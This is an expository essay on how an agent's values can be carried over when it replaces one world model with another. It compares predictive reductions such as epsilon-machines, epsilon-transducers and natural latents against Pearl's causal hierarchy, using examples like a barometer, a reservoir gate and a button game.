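# Observational and interventional minimality: which reduced world models keep the causal facts that values depend on

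## Translating values between world models, and why causes matter

A world model describes the states the world can be in and how those states produce observations and respond to actions. Decision theorists usually describe values by a utility function, which gives every state a number, with higher numbers for better states. An agent with both can plan by using the model to predict where each action is likely to lead, then taking the action with the highest expected utility. *General agents contain world models* (2025) notes that the statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality behaves as if it had a world model and a utility function.

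A utility function defined over the states of one world model assigns no values to the states of another. An agent that replaces a mistaken model with a better one may therefore predict the world more accurately but have no way to rank the outcomes it predicts.

Peter de Blanc (2011) first stated this problem formally in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He calls a world model an "ontology." An agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new ontology in which its goal may have no clear meaning. He imagines an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so its utility does too. Then the agent learns quantum mechanics, where atoms are not clearly bounded objects and may not appear in the model at all. One way to avoid the crisis is to define utility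 over the agent's sensory inputs, which do not change with the model. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

De Blanc's own method works on models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves probabilistically to its next state, and that state produces an observation. De Blanc looks for a map φ from the states of the new model, O₁, to the states of the old model, O₀. If U is the utility function on O₀, the translated utility is U∘φ, which gives each state of O₁ the utility of the corresponding state of O₀. The map may be probabilistic and spread one state of O₁ over several states of O₀, whose utilities are then averaged.

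Many maps are possible, so he needs a standard for a good one. The map should not depend on how the states are labeled, and when the two models have the same structure, it should match them exactly. To measure how close a map comes to this, he compares two predictions of an action's result. One is made directly in the new model. The other is made by translating the present state into the old model, applying the action there, and translating the result back. He does the same in the opposite direction and for the observations, adds up the discrepancies, and searches for the map with the smallest total.

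De Blanc's test case is an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers that there are five. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found several local optima. The best map sent each end to the matching end and split the middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares. The translated utility was 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large models.

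### A canonical target

The search would be unnecessary if every model could be reduced to a canonical target, a smallest form that the world's behaviour determines uniquely, up to relabelling, whatever vocabulary the modeller chose. The agent would reduce its old model to this form and restate its values there. It would then reduce its new model to the same form and carry the values across state by state.

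In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) look for small simulated worlds in which to test AI agents. They start from an interface, which gives the probabilities of every sequence of outcomes given every sequence of actions. A world model for an interface is any process of hidden states in which the current state and action contain everything in the past that bears on the current outcome, and future actions do not influence earlier states. Many models meet these conditions for the same interface, including one that stores the entire history. Merging histories in that model whenever they give the same probabilities for all future outcomes under all future actions produces a smaller model called the epsilon-transducer. Rosas and colleagues prove that every predictive model of the interface, meaning one whose states hold only information from the past, reduces to the epsilon-transducer.

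If the old and new models generate the same interface, then their smallest predictive forms match, and they match in only one way, because no two states of the smallest form give the same predictions. De Blanc's two corridors do not generate the same interface, since three steps from the left end reach the right end in only one of them. Neither corridor can be reduced, because no two of its squares behave alike under every series of moves. Reduction removes only differences of description, so something like de Blanc's fitted map is still necessary where the models disagree about what will happen.

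In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) also start from agreement about predictions. They consider two agents who assign the same probabilities to their observations but explain them with different hidden variables, and ask when one agent can be sure that its hidden variable is a function of the other's. This requires that separate parts of the world be independent of one another given the variable, and that each part alone be enough to recover it. They call such a variable a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which approximately qualifies because any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it and, given the temperature, the details of distant chunks are independent. De Blanc's agent, which values a fixed temperature, may therefore be able to carry that value over to a new world model, but it remains an open question how many values resemble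 temperature in this way.

### When a reduction preserves a value

A reduction sorts situations into cells and keeps only which cell each situation is in. It preserves a utility function exactly when the function factors through the partition, meaning that it assigns the same utility to every situation in a given cell. If all the situations in a cell have the same utility, we can assign that utility to the cell. If even two of them differ, no single number for the cell is right for both, so the reduction doesn't preserve the function.

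Whether a partition meets this criterion depends on the utility function. A partition that merges nothing preserves every utility function but saves no space, while a partition with a single cell preserves only constant utility functions. When a utility function doesn't factor through the partition, the error depends on the spread between the highest and lowest utilities in each cell. Assigning a cell the midpoint of its range limits the error to half the spread, and no other value guarantees a smaller error, though the error may be tolerable if the spread is small.

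Suppose Ana or Ben can open a reservoir gate, and a field floods if either does. The agent's old model has variables for who opened the gate, but its new model, which predicts the water better, has variables only for water levels. After a flood the agent must bill someone, and its value is that only whoever caused the flood should pay. Under the old model, billing Ana is worth 1 if Ana alone opened the gate and 0 if Ben alone did. The water level is the same either way, so the new model puts both situations in one cell. The spread within that cell is as large as it can be, and the value does not factor through the new model. A preference for keeping the field dry would still factor, because it depends only on the water level.

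A probabilistic map like de Blanc's could split the flooded state between "Ana did it" and "Ben did it". This would make U∘φ well defined, but it would not preserve the original value. Suppose Ana causes three floods in four. Billing Ana then scores 0.75 and billing Ben 0.25, so the agent always bills Ana, even for Ben's floods. An agent with the old model might also guess Ana without further evidence, but it would change its guess if it found Ben's boots by the gate. The new model cannot represent the boots, so its agent cannot make that correction.

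A richer model than this one would keep Ana's hand on the lever somewhere among its particles, and replacement models often are richer. But the proposal is to *reduce* the richer model before restating the values, and the reduction discards a detail like Ana's hand if it makes no difference to anything the agent will later observe. *General agents contain world models* cites a result by Richens and Everitt (2024) that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. So a capable agent may well have the causal facts to begin with, but it could lose them when it reduces its model to the canonical form.

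A record of who opened the gate is also not enough. "Ana opened it" supports "Ana caused the flood" only together with the rule that the field floods if either of them opens the gate. If the dam had already burst upstream, the same record would not support that conclusion. A value about causes depends on both events and the rules that connect them, and stating those rules requires additional tools.

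### Seeing, doing and what would have happened

A structural causal model is a set of equations that fixes each variable from its direct causes and a background term, together with probabilities for the background terms. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, give the definition in full generality. The standard illustration has three variables. When the air pressure drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and shortly afterwards a storm arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) credits the example to Jeffrey (1969) and uses it to show that a regular connection need not be a causal one. With some invented numbers, the equations might be these:

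- Pressure: low on 20 per cent of days, at random.
- Mercury: low if and only if the pressure is low.
- Storm: draw a random number between 0 and 1 each day, independently of the pressure. On a low-pressure day a storm comes if the number is below 0.8, and on any other day if it is below 0.1.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to x from outside and leaves the other variables' equations unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that an intervention replaces the equation for X with X = x. The effects then spread only to variables that depend on X, and the causes of X keep their values.

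When the mercury in the barometer is low, the chance of a storm is 0.8. Forcing the mercury down doesn't change the air pressure, so the chance of a storm is the same as on an average day, 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. An agent that has only observed the mercury and the storms can't work this out, because its data fit equally well with a model in which the mercury causes the storms, with the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1. In that model, forcing the mercury down raises the chance of a storm to 0.8, and an agent that wanted to protect a roof would have reason to hold the mercury up.

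Questions about what would have happened otherwise need one more step, which is to infer the background from what did happen. Suppose the pressure fell yesterday and a storm came, and we want to know whether it would have come if the pressure had stayed high. Since there was a storm at low pressure, yesterday's random number was below 0.8. We keep that background, set the pressure to high, and solve the equations again. A storm still comes if the number was below 0.1, which has a chance of 0.1/0.8, or one in eight. This is a little more than the one in ten that do(pressure = high) gives for an ordinary day, because a day that had a storm is more likely to have had background conditions that favor storms.

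Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arranges these questions in a hierarchy. Questions about seeing have the form P(y | x), the probability of y given that one observes x. Questions about doing have the form P(y | do(x)). Counterfactual questions have the form P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ in fact occurred. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) points out that questions about doing are typically about the future and counterfactual ones about the past. In the reservoir case, suppose Ana and Ben each independently open the gate on one day in ten.

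| Kind of question | Barometer | Reservoir gate |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | The mercury is low. Chance of a storm: 0.8 | The field has flooded. Chance that Ana opened the gate: 0.53 |
| Doing | Someone forces the mercury down. Chance of a storm: 0.24 | Someone keeps Ana from the gate. Chance of a flood: 0.1 |
| What would have happened | The mercury fell and a storm came. Chance of a storm had someone held the mercury up: 1 | Ana opened the gate and the field flooded. Chance that it would have stayed dry had she not: 0.9 |

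The bill turns on the bottom row. Pearl describes the rule in civil courts that a defendant is to blame for an injury if, but for the defendant's action, the injury would more likely than not have failed to occur. At 0.9, Ana pays. But change the story slightly, so that both of them open the gate whenever a foreman telephones, which he does on one day in ten, and never otherwise. Keeping Ana from the gate still leaves a 0.1 chance of a flood, exactly as before. Yet on any day when Ana did open it, Ben did too, and the field would have flooded without her. The 0.9 has become 0. (The same reasoning lets Ben off as well, which is awkward, and is one reason why actual causation, the question of which event caused an outcome in a particular case, needs a theory of its own.)

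A model at one level of this hierarchy can answer questions at the levels below it, but in general not at the levels above. A model that determines every counterfactual also determines the effects of interventions, and a model that determines those effects also determines what passive observation would show, since observing is intervening on nothing. To illustrate why the reverse does not generally hold, Pearl gives the example of a drug trial, which nobody can re-run on the patients who took the drug to see how they would have fared without it. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, by Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, proves that for almost all structural causal models, observational data do not determine the answers to interventional and counterfactual questions.

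This matters to the proposal because reducing a model means treating some situations as equivalent, and the hierarchy offers at least three standards for doing so. Two situations could count as equivalent when they agree on everything a passive observer would see, or only when they also agree on the result of every intervention, or only when they agree on the counterfactuals too. Each standard yields its own partition and candidate for the canonical form. According to *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025), the three levels together contain all the causal information that a structural causal model entails, so the strictest standard should be safe for values about causes. But it may merge very little, and it requires facts that we may be unable to learn from observation or experiment. Which kind of equivalence must a reduced model respect to preserve a value like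 the one about Ana, Ben and the bill, and does the world's behaviour alone determine the resulting model?

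## States that keep only what a passive observer needs

An observer who watches a process without touching it has no use for a detail of the past unless the detail changes the odds of something still to come. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, build a definition on this idea. Two histories are causally equivalent when

P(future | first history) = P(future | second history)

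for every possible future, however long. Equivalent histories form a class, and each class is a causal state of the process. The causal states, together with the probabilities of moving from one to another, make up the process's epsilon-machine.

### Building an epsilon-machine by hand

*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) uses the Golden Mean process as one of several small examples. The process produces a string of 0s and 1s. After a 1, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 0, it is always 1, so two 0s never appear in a row.

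1. Sort the histories by the odds they give for the next symbol. Every history that ends in 1 gives even odds, and every history that ends in 0 makes a 1 certain. This yields two classes, A (the last symbol was 1) and B (the last symbol was 0).
2. Check whether the odds for the next two symbols split either class, then the next three, and so on. From A, the next two symbols are 01 with probability 1/2, and 10 or 11 with probability 1/4 each. From B, they are 10 or 11 with probability 1/2 each. These odds are the same for every history in the class, and longer futures split nothing either, because the next symbol alone settles which class the process enters. A and B are therefore the causal states.
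3. Find the transitions. From A, a 1 leads back to A and a 0 leads to B, each with probability 1/2. From B, a 1 leads to A with certainty.
4. Find how often the process is in each state. It enters B only from A, and on half of its visits to A, so B is half as common as A. The probabilities are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B.

The entropy of these two probabilities, about 0.918 bits, is the average amount of information about the past that an observer must keep to predict as well as possible. An observer who has recorded a million symbols can discard all but the last one and predict just as well.

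### Sufficiency, minimality and uniqueness

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove three theorems that make causal states a candidate for the canonical target. The first is sufficiency, which means that the current causal state predicts the future as well as the entire history does.

The second property is minimality. Suppose another partition of histories puts part of A and part of B in one cell. A forecast made from that cell averages two different forecasts, which leaves more uncertainty than using each forecast for its own histories. So any partition that predicts as well as the full history can subdivide causal states but cannot combine histories from different ones, and subdividing them never lowers the entropy.

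The third theorem establishes uniqueness. Any partition that predicts equally well and has the same entropy is identical to this one, except perhaps on a set of histories with total probability zero.

An agent could model the Golden Mean process by its last two symbols. This model has three states, 01, 11 and 10, each with probability 1/3, and it predicts as well as the full history does. Separating 01 from 11 raises its state entropy to about 1.585 bits without improving its predictions. A function g maps 01 and 11 to causal state A, and 10 to causal state B. The theorems guarantee such a map to the causal states for every model whose states depend only on the observed history and predict as well as that history.

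This uniqueness is attractive for translating values between models. If the old and new models both predict the same observations perfectly, each has its own g mapping to the same causal states, so nobody has to fit a map as de Blanc did. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) accordingly calls the epsilon-machine a "canonical representation." But uniqueness doesn't guarantee that the causal states can express the agent's values. If the agent prefers 11 to 01, its utility function does not factor through g, so no utility function over A and B can express that preference.

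The current causal state and the next observation together determine the next causal state, so a discarded detail cannot become relevant for prediction later. If a later event could make the detail matter, the two histories that differ in it would already give different probabilities to futures that include that event, and they would not have been merged into one state.

Shalizi (2016), in *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes*, cites a theorem of Blackwell and Girshick that under any loss function, the best strategy needs only a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that keeps all the relevant information in the data. Causal states are sufficient statistics for the future, so they are enough for an agent whose gains or losses depend on how its choice fits what happens next. They may not be enough for the agent at the reservoir,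 whose gains or losses depend on how its bill fits something that has already happened. A statistic that is sufficient for the future need not keep all the relevant information about the past.

The proofs in the 1999 paper assume a process with discrete values, exactly known probabilities and statistics that do not change over time. A single flood hardly meets the last condition, but Shalizi credits the probabilist Frank Knight with a much more general version from 1975 that allows changing statistics and continuous time. Shalizi also notes that smaller models with hidden states can exist. In such a model, an observer can only assign probabilities to the hidden states, and those assignments correspond to the causal states.

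### Why physicists call these states causal

The definition of a causal state does not involve intervention. Crutchfield and Young introduced the name in 1989, and Shalizi and Crutchfield write that causality enters "only in an extremely weak sense." They take this sense from Hume, for whom one kind of event causes another if the second always follows the first, and they loosen it to allow a fixed distribution of successors rather than a single one. On their account, if one state follows another, the earlier state is a cause of the later one, and minimality guarantees that no other event comes between the two and makes them independent.

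Shalizi and Moore (2003), in *What Is a Macrostate?*, give a better defence of the name. Once we know the current causal state, knowing the past does not improve our predictions of the future. Philosophers call this screening off and have long treated it as essential to causation, and statistical methods for discovering causes rely on it. Shalizi and Moore say that it justifies the name "in part." Shalizi later endorses the name even less. He prefers "predictive states" and says that physicists use the word "causal" more casually than statisticians do. The construction selects among trajectories that occur naturally and does not make any trajectory occur. He still finds the screening-off properties suggestive.

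The barometer from the previous section shows how misleading the name "causal state" can be. Suppose an observer reads the mercury every morning and notes the weather every afternoon. After the morning reading there are two causal states, one with a 0.8 chance of a storm and one with a 0.1 chance. Low mercury regularly precedes storms, and once the observer has read the barometer, no earlier observation improves the forecast. Low mercury therefore passes the 1999 test for a cause, even though forcing the mercury down does not make a storm more likely.

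If the observer also sees the air pressure, it still ends up with the same two states, because in this example the mercury is low exactly when the pressure is. Each state now contains both facts, but the observer cannot learn from watching, however long it watches, whether the low pressure or the low mercury brings the storm.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell study translation using a model's hidden variables instead of its histories. They define a natural latent Λ over two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, as one that satisfies mediation (the parts are independent given Λ) and redundancy (each part alone determines Λ).

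Suppose an old model and a new one assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and each has a hidden variable that satisfies mediation. The theorem is that the old variable is a function of every mediating variable the new model could use if and only if the old variable is a natural latent.

If the old variable is a natural latent, X₁ and X₂ each determine it. X₁ and X₂ are independent given the new variable, so they share no information beyond it, and the new variable must therefore determine the old one. Conversely, the new model could use X₁ as its hidden variable, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known, or it could use X₂ for the same reason. To guarantee that the new variable determines the old one in both cases, X₁ and X₂ must each determine the old variable, which is the redundancy condition.

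The result allows for some error. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, and knowing the second majority leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first. A model with a variable for the coin's bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

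A causal state is a natural latent of the past, X₁, and the future, X₂, if the future determines it. The other conditions already hold, because the state makes the past and future independent and the past determines it. The future determines the state in a process that repeats 01 forever, but not in the Golden Mean process. There, a future that begins with 0 must have started from A, but one that begins with 1 is equally likely to have started from A or B. Barnett and Crutchfield's figures for the Golden Mean process are about 0.25 bits of information shared between past and future and 0.918 bits held in the state. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that these two quantities are equal only when the future determines the state.

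If a natural latent between past and future exists, it must match the causal state. The natural latent determines the causal state because it depends only on the past and fully predicts the future. The causal state also determines the natural latent, because past and future are independent given the causal state. Every process has causal states, but many have no exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee therefore applies to fewer variables, but it allows the new model's hidden variable to be almost anything that explains the connection between past and future.

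Both conditions concern a single joint distribution over the observed parts and the hidden variable. Wentworth and Lorell take this distribution as given and draw the conditions as diagrams whose arrows express only properties of the distribution, not the effects of interventions.

Suppose two barometers always show the same reading. In one model, air pressure moves both. In another, a hidden wire makes the second copy the first. Both models have the same distribution over the two readings and the same natural latent, high or low, so by the theorem, the latent translates perfectly between them. But pushing down the mercury in the first barometer moves the second only if there is a wire. An agent that values leaving other people's instruments alone needs to know which model is right, and the agent cannot learn this from the translated variable. A stricter definition could also require the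 latent to stay stable under intervention, but the translation theorem does not require this.

### Who opened the gate

In two possible histories of the reservoir, the agent watches exactly one person open the gate and then sees the field flood. The person is Ana in one history and Ben in the other. The water then drains the same way in both, and nothing else that happens later depends on who opened the gate. Both histories give the same probabilities for every future, so they belong to one causal state.

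Any utility function on the merged state that penalizes Ben, but not Ana, for a flood Ben caused must also penalize Ben for a flood Ana caused. The agent knew who caused the flood until it reduced its model, which left its predictions exactly as good as before.

Now add a log in which whoever opens the gate signs their name, and suppose that somebody will read it. The two histories give different probabilities for what the reader will find, so they stay apart. Since the definition covers futures of every length, they stay apart even if nobody reads the log for ten years. They also stay apart if the log is unreliable, as long as Ana's name is at least slightly more likely to appear after Ana's floods than after Ben's. (An agent that has to estimate its states from limited data will still merge histories whose traces are too faint to detect.)

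The general rule is that past causes survive only through their future traces. This has two consequences that may be less obvious.

A cause can drop out of the model after its trace has appeared. Suppose somebody reads the log on Friday, and neither the log nor the reading has any further effect. The histories are in different causal states on Thursday but have merged by Saturday, so an agent that sends its bills on Mondays can no longer use the model to tell them apart. In practice, a reading usually leaves further traces, such as a letter or a memory, and the distinction lasts as long as they do.

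The other is that the states track the trace even when it is false. Suppose Ben opens the gate and signs Ana's name, leaving no other evidence. The future looks exactly as it would if Ana had opened the gate and signed her own name, so the two histories merge into one state, even for an agent that watched Ben do it. A utility function on the causal states can favor billing the person whose name will turn up in the log. That matches billing the person who caused the flood only if people sign honestly.

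Natural latents require more evidence than causal states do. If opening the gate leaves no trace, "who opened the gate" fails redundancy, and a new model can leave it out. It still fails if only the log reveals the name, because redundancy requires a second part of the world to reveal it too. Now suppose that Ana's and Ben's boots also leave distinct prints by the gate, and that both the log and the prints are always accurate. Then "who opened the gate" is a natural latent over the log and the prints, because either is enough to recover it and nothing else connects them. Any new model that makes the same predictions about both, and has a hidden variable that explains why they match, must contain the answer. A value about past causes is therefore easiest to carry over to a new model when the cause has left several independent traces.

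Whether a trace counts depends on what the agent treats as an observation. In a detailed physical model, Ana's hand on the lever may leave a trace among the particles for a very long time. But Shalizi and Moore start from the variables that an observer can observe and is interested in, and they claim uniqueness only relative to those variables. An agent that includes the log in its observations gets a different epsilon-machine from one that includes only water levels. The world's behaviour does not determine which set of observations to use, so the canonical target still depends on a choice by the modeller.

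The states of an epsilon-machine also depend on how the agent behaves, because the agent's bills count as observations like any others. If the agent bills people according to what it saw, the future depends on who opened the gate, and this alone keeps the histories apart. If it starts to bill Ana every time, and there is no other trace of who opened the gate, the histories merge. Likewise, if the agent always leaves the log in a drawer and nobody else looks, futures in which someone reads it have probability zero, and the histories merge even though the agent could open the drawer tomorrow. This dependence is awkward when the agent is supposed to use the states to decide how to behave. The epsilon-transducer removes it by comparing histories under every sequence of actions, including actions that the agent never takes.

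## States that keep what happens under every course of action

Barnett and Crutchfield define the epsilon-transducer for a channel, which turns each sequence of inputs into a probability distribution over sequences of outputs. If the inputs are an agent's actions and the outputs are its observations, the channel is what Rosas and colleagues call an interface. A history is now a joint record of past inputs and outputs. Two histories are equivalent when

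P(future outputs | future inputs, first history) = P(future outputs | future inputs, second history)

for every sequence of future inputs and every sequence of future outputs. The equivalence classes are the channel's causal states, and together with the probabilities of moving between them they make up the epsilon-transducer. The definition assigns no probabilities to the inputs, so the agent's habits no longer affect which histories merge.

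Barnett and Crutchfield assume that the channel has an output distribution for every input sequence and that outputs never depend on later inputs. They call a channel with the second property "causal", but this property only rules out influence that runs backwards in time.

### A light and a button

Suppose that in each round of a game, a light shows red or green with equal chance, and the player then chooses whether to press a button. An alarm sounds if the player presses the button while the light is red, and otherwise there is silence. The rounds are independent. To fit the definition, let each input be the choice of whether to press, and let the output be the resulting alarm or silence and the colour of the next light.

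If the player never presses, an observer sees a random series of colours and hears nothing. Red and green then give the same probabilities for everything that follows, so the passive model has one state after the light has shown. The transducer has two states, even though nobody has ever pressed, because the input "press" makes an alarm certain after red and impossible after green.

Now suppose the player presses with probability *q*, whatever the colour. For any *q* above zero, red and green give different probabilities for an alarm, so the passive model needs two states as well. Each occurs half the time, so the model needs 1 bit of memory. But the colour helps prediction only in rounds with a press, where it matches the alarm or silence exactly and so gives 1 bit of information. On average, it gives *q* bits about what follows.

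| The player presses | States of the passive model | Memory it uses | What the colour tells about the future | States of the transducer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 |
| One round in 100 | 2 | 1 bit | 0.01 bits | 2 |
| Every other round on average | 2 | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 2 |
| Always | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 |

In this game, a little random pressing is enough in theory to fix the passive model. But a large world model will probably have to be compressed approximately, and then the second row of the table is a problem. Suppose a designer scores the model by subtracting 1 point for each bit of memory and adding β points for each bit of information about the future. Whatever summary of the colour the model keeps, each bit of it yields *q* bits of prediction, so keeping the colour raises the score only if β is greater than 1/*q*. With one press in 100 rounds, β would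 have to be greater than 100, and at any lower value the best model drops the colour altogether. Approximate compression can thus discard a fact about what an action would do simply because the action is rare.

The exact transducer does not have this problem, but an approximate one might. Barnett and Crutchfield measure how well a set of states predicts by averaging over inputs from a particular process. If that process presses one time in 100, the colour again contributes 0.01 bits to the measure. To avoid this in a smaller transducer, a designer could limit the error under the worst input sequence instead of the average error. Rosas and colleagues require perfect reconstruction and leave approximate reductions to future work.

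### One partition for all inputs

The epsilon-machine's states are sufficient, minimal and unique for prediction. Barnett and Crutchfield prove the same of the transducer's states for predicting future outputs given future inputs. No partition that predicts as well has lower entropy, whichever process supplies the inputs, and any that has the same entropy under every input process is essentially the same partition.

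The words "under every input process" are necessary in the uniqueness theorem. In one of the paper's examples, a channel outputs 1 only if the present and previous inputs are both 0, so its state is the previous input. If the input is always 1, the channel stays in one state and the entropy is 0 bits. If the inputs are fair coin flips, it spends half its time in each state and the entropy is 1 bit. A wasteful partition that stored the last two inputs would also have an entropy of 0 bits under the constant stream of 1s, so comparing entropies under that stream alone would not reveal which partition is smaller. The channel alone determines which states there are, although the agent's actions affect how often each one occurs.

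Researchers in reinforcement learning arrived at much the same idea and called it predictive state representations. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the connection. A test is a finite series of future actions paired with a series of observations, and a predictive state representation describes a history by the probability that each test would succeed. In practice it uses a small set of core tests. The transducer's states are the classes of histories that give every test the same probability of success. In the game, the test "press, and hear the alarm" is enough to separate the states, because it succeeds with probability 1 after red and 0 after green.

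### Reducing a model by bisimulation

Barnett and Crutchfield's theorems are about partitions of histories. An agent's world model may have other kinds of states, and Rosas and colleagues show how to reduce these using bisimulation, which merges states that behave alike. Two states may share a class only if, under every action, both have the same probability of producing each combination of output and next-state class.

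An algorithm can find the coarsest such grouping by first grouping states that give the same probabilities for the next output under each action. It then splits any group whose members differ in which groups they lead to, and repeats this until nothing splits. For example, if a player's model of the game stores the last two lights, its states are red-red, green-red, red-green and green-green. Pressing sounds the alarm after red-red and green-red but not after the other two, so the algorithm starts with two groups. Every state leads to a new red light or a new green one with equal chance, so neither group splits, and the result is the transducer.

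Rosas and colleagues use bisimulation to reduce every predictive world model to the epsilon-transducer. Once the history is known, the state of such a model gives no further information about future outputs, so each state must give the same predictions as every history that can lead to it. Histories in different causal states give different predictions, so they can't lead to the same model state. Each model state therefore falls within one causal state, and merging the states with equal predictions yields the epsilon-transducer. Their version also has a starting time and lets the transition rules change over time, so it can handle a flood that happens once.

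The restriction to predictive models matters. Rosas and colleagues describe a robot that can move the top card of a 13-card deck to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and that sees only the top card's colour. A model that stores the deck's full order has 13! states, about 6.2 billion. It isn't predictive, because the order includes facts the robot can't learn from its past. If six cards are red and seven are black, bisimulation merges these states into 1,716, one for each possible sequence of colours.

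The epsilon-transducer generates the same interface as the other reduced model, but its states contain only what the robot can work out from its own history. Rosas and colleagues estimate that it has roughly 13² states, reasoning that the robot only has to count the red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle. These counts are enough to predict the next card at first, but a robot that keeps moving cards to the bottom will see the same cards again in the same order, so it must also remember the order of the colours. This gives about 3,400 states.

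To get the transducer from a model with hidden states, the agent first replaces the hidden states with its beliefs, the probabilities it assigns to them given its history. Rosas and colleagues prove that these beliefs, updated by Bayes' rule, form a model of the same interface. Because the beliefs depend only on the past, the theorem applies, and bisimulation then reduces the belief model to the transducer. The agent can use these two steps to reduce an old and a new model to the same transducer, however different their hidden states were.

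The two steps together may lose information that the agent's values depend on. The first turns a utility function on hidden states into an expected utility on beliefs, which loses nothing that the agent could have known. But bisimulation then merges beliefs that predict the same observations, and two such beliefs can disagree about something the agent values. For example, it merges the belief that Ana did it with the belief that Ben did it if nothing will ever reveal who did.

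### Inputs are interventions

The transducer's definition conditions on future inputs, and so far we have treated "given that the player presses" as if it meant "if the player were to press". The first is a question about observation and the second is about intervention, and they can have different answers.

*A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) shows how an agent goes wrong when it treats its own actions as observations rather than interventions. The agent doesn't know which of several possible worlds it is in, but it has a suitable policy for each. It gives each world a weight, picks one at random according to the weights, and takes the action that suits that world. In passive prediction, the best way to update the weights is to apply Bayes' rule to everything in the record. The paper shows that this method breaks down when the record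 contains the agent's own actions.

Suppose the player in the game earns a coin for every press that doesn't set off the alarm, but doesn't know how the alarm is wired. In the red world, a press sets it off when the light is red, and in the green world, when the light is green. The player gives each world a weight of one half. The light shows red. The player picks one of the worlds at random, gets the green world, where pressing now is safe, and presses. If it treats its own press as evidence, it will reason that a player suited to the red world never presses after red, and raise the weight of the green world from one half to 1 before learning whether the alarm sounds. If the alarm then sounds, the player has already ruled out the only world in which that could happen.

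Their correction leaves the agent's own actions out of the evidence. The weight of world *m* is proportional to

prior(*m*) × the product, over all past steps, of P(observation | *m*, earlier history, action).

The actions still appear because the agent's observations depend on them, but no factor measures how likely the action itself was in world *m*. Both weights therefore remain at one half after the press. An alarm then correctly raises the red world's weight to 1, and silence raises the green world's weight to 1. Ortega and Braun compare this to a statistician who fits a model to data and then uses it to simulate more data. She would not treat the simulated data as new evidence, since they only reflect what she already believed.

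In the naive model, the unknown world influences both the agent's actions and its observations. Treating an action as an intervention removes the unknown world's influence on that action but keeps the action's influence on later observations.

The same mistake can arise when somebody else supplies the inputs. Suppose an operator who can see the light presses the button exactly when it is red. An agent in the next room sees the button and hears the alarm, but cannot see the light. In its records every press comes with an alarm, so P(alarm | press) = 1. If the agent pressed the button, the alarm would sound half the time, so P(alarm | do(press)) = 0.5. The two probabilities differ because the hidden colour affects both the input and the output. A transducer built from these records would have a single state in which pressing always sounds the alarm. An agent that used it and wanted quiet would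 never press the button, though half of its presses would be harmless.

This cannot happen with an agent's own actions if the record contains everything that influenced its choices. To derive the rule for updating beliefs, Rosas and colleagues rely on such an assumption, namely that actions depend on the history and not on the hidden state. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that acts only on what it has recorded, but it fails if the agent reacts to a sensor missing from the record, or if someone is modelling another person's choices from outside.

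Even without a hidden factor, the records may leave out the inputs that matter. Barnett and Crutchfield describe a channel that copies its input after an even number of 1s in a row and flips it after an odd number. They feed it a process in which 1s always come in blocks of even length. A 0 therefore never arrives after an odd number of 1s, and even endless observation would not reveal what the channel does with a 0 in that position. Infinitely many channels turn this input process into the same output process, so passive data may not determine the channel, even though the transducer is unique once the channel is given.

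### Models of the environment, the agent and the pair

An agent that learns a model from its own experience constantly faces this gap, because its experience covers only the actions it tends to take. To study this difference, Baltieri and colleagues build three canonical models from the same record of actions and observations. The environment model predicts observations under every sequence of actions, and is the epsilon-transducer described above. The agent model predicts actions under every sequence of observations. The joint model is the epsilon-machine of the actions and observations that the agent and its environment actually produce together.

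The three can differ greatly in size. In the paper's running example, the environment contains a hidden bit. The agent can reset the bit to a fresh coin flip or hold it unchanged, and after either action it gets a reading of the bit that is sometimes wrong. Prediction depends only on the number of 1s minus the number of 0s the agent has read since the last reset. Because the agent can keep holding forever, this difference can be any whole number, so the environment model has infinitely many states.

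Baltieri and colleagues then connect the environment to a simple controller that resets, holds once, sometimes holds once more, and resets again. The controller gets at most three readings of the same bit, so the difference stays between −3 and 3 and the joint model is finite. The joint model also merges histories that the environment model keeps apart. Once the controller has finished holding, it always resets, so what it has learned about the bit is irrelevant to what the controller and environment will do. But someone deciding whether to hold once more instead would need those readings.

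The joint model can also be too fine. If the player presses in every second round, the joint model must track whether the current round is one of those, while the environment model only needs the colour of the light. In general, neither model's partition refines the other's.

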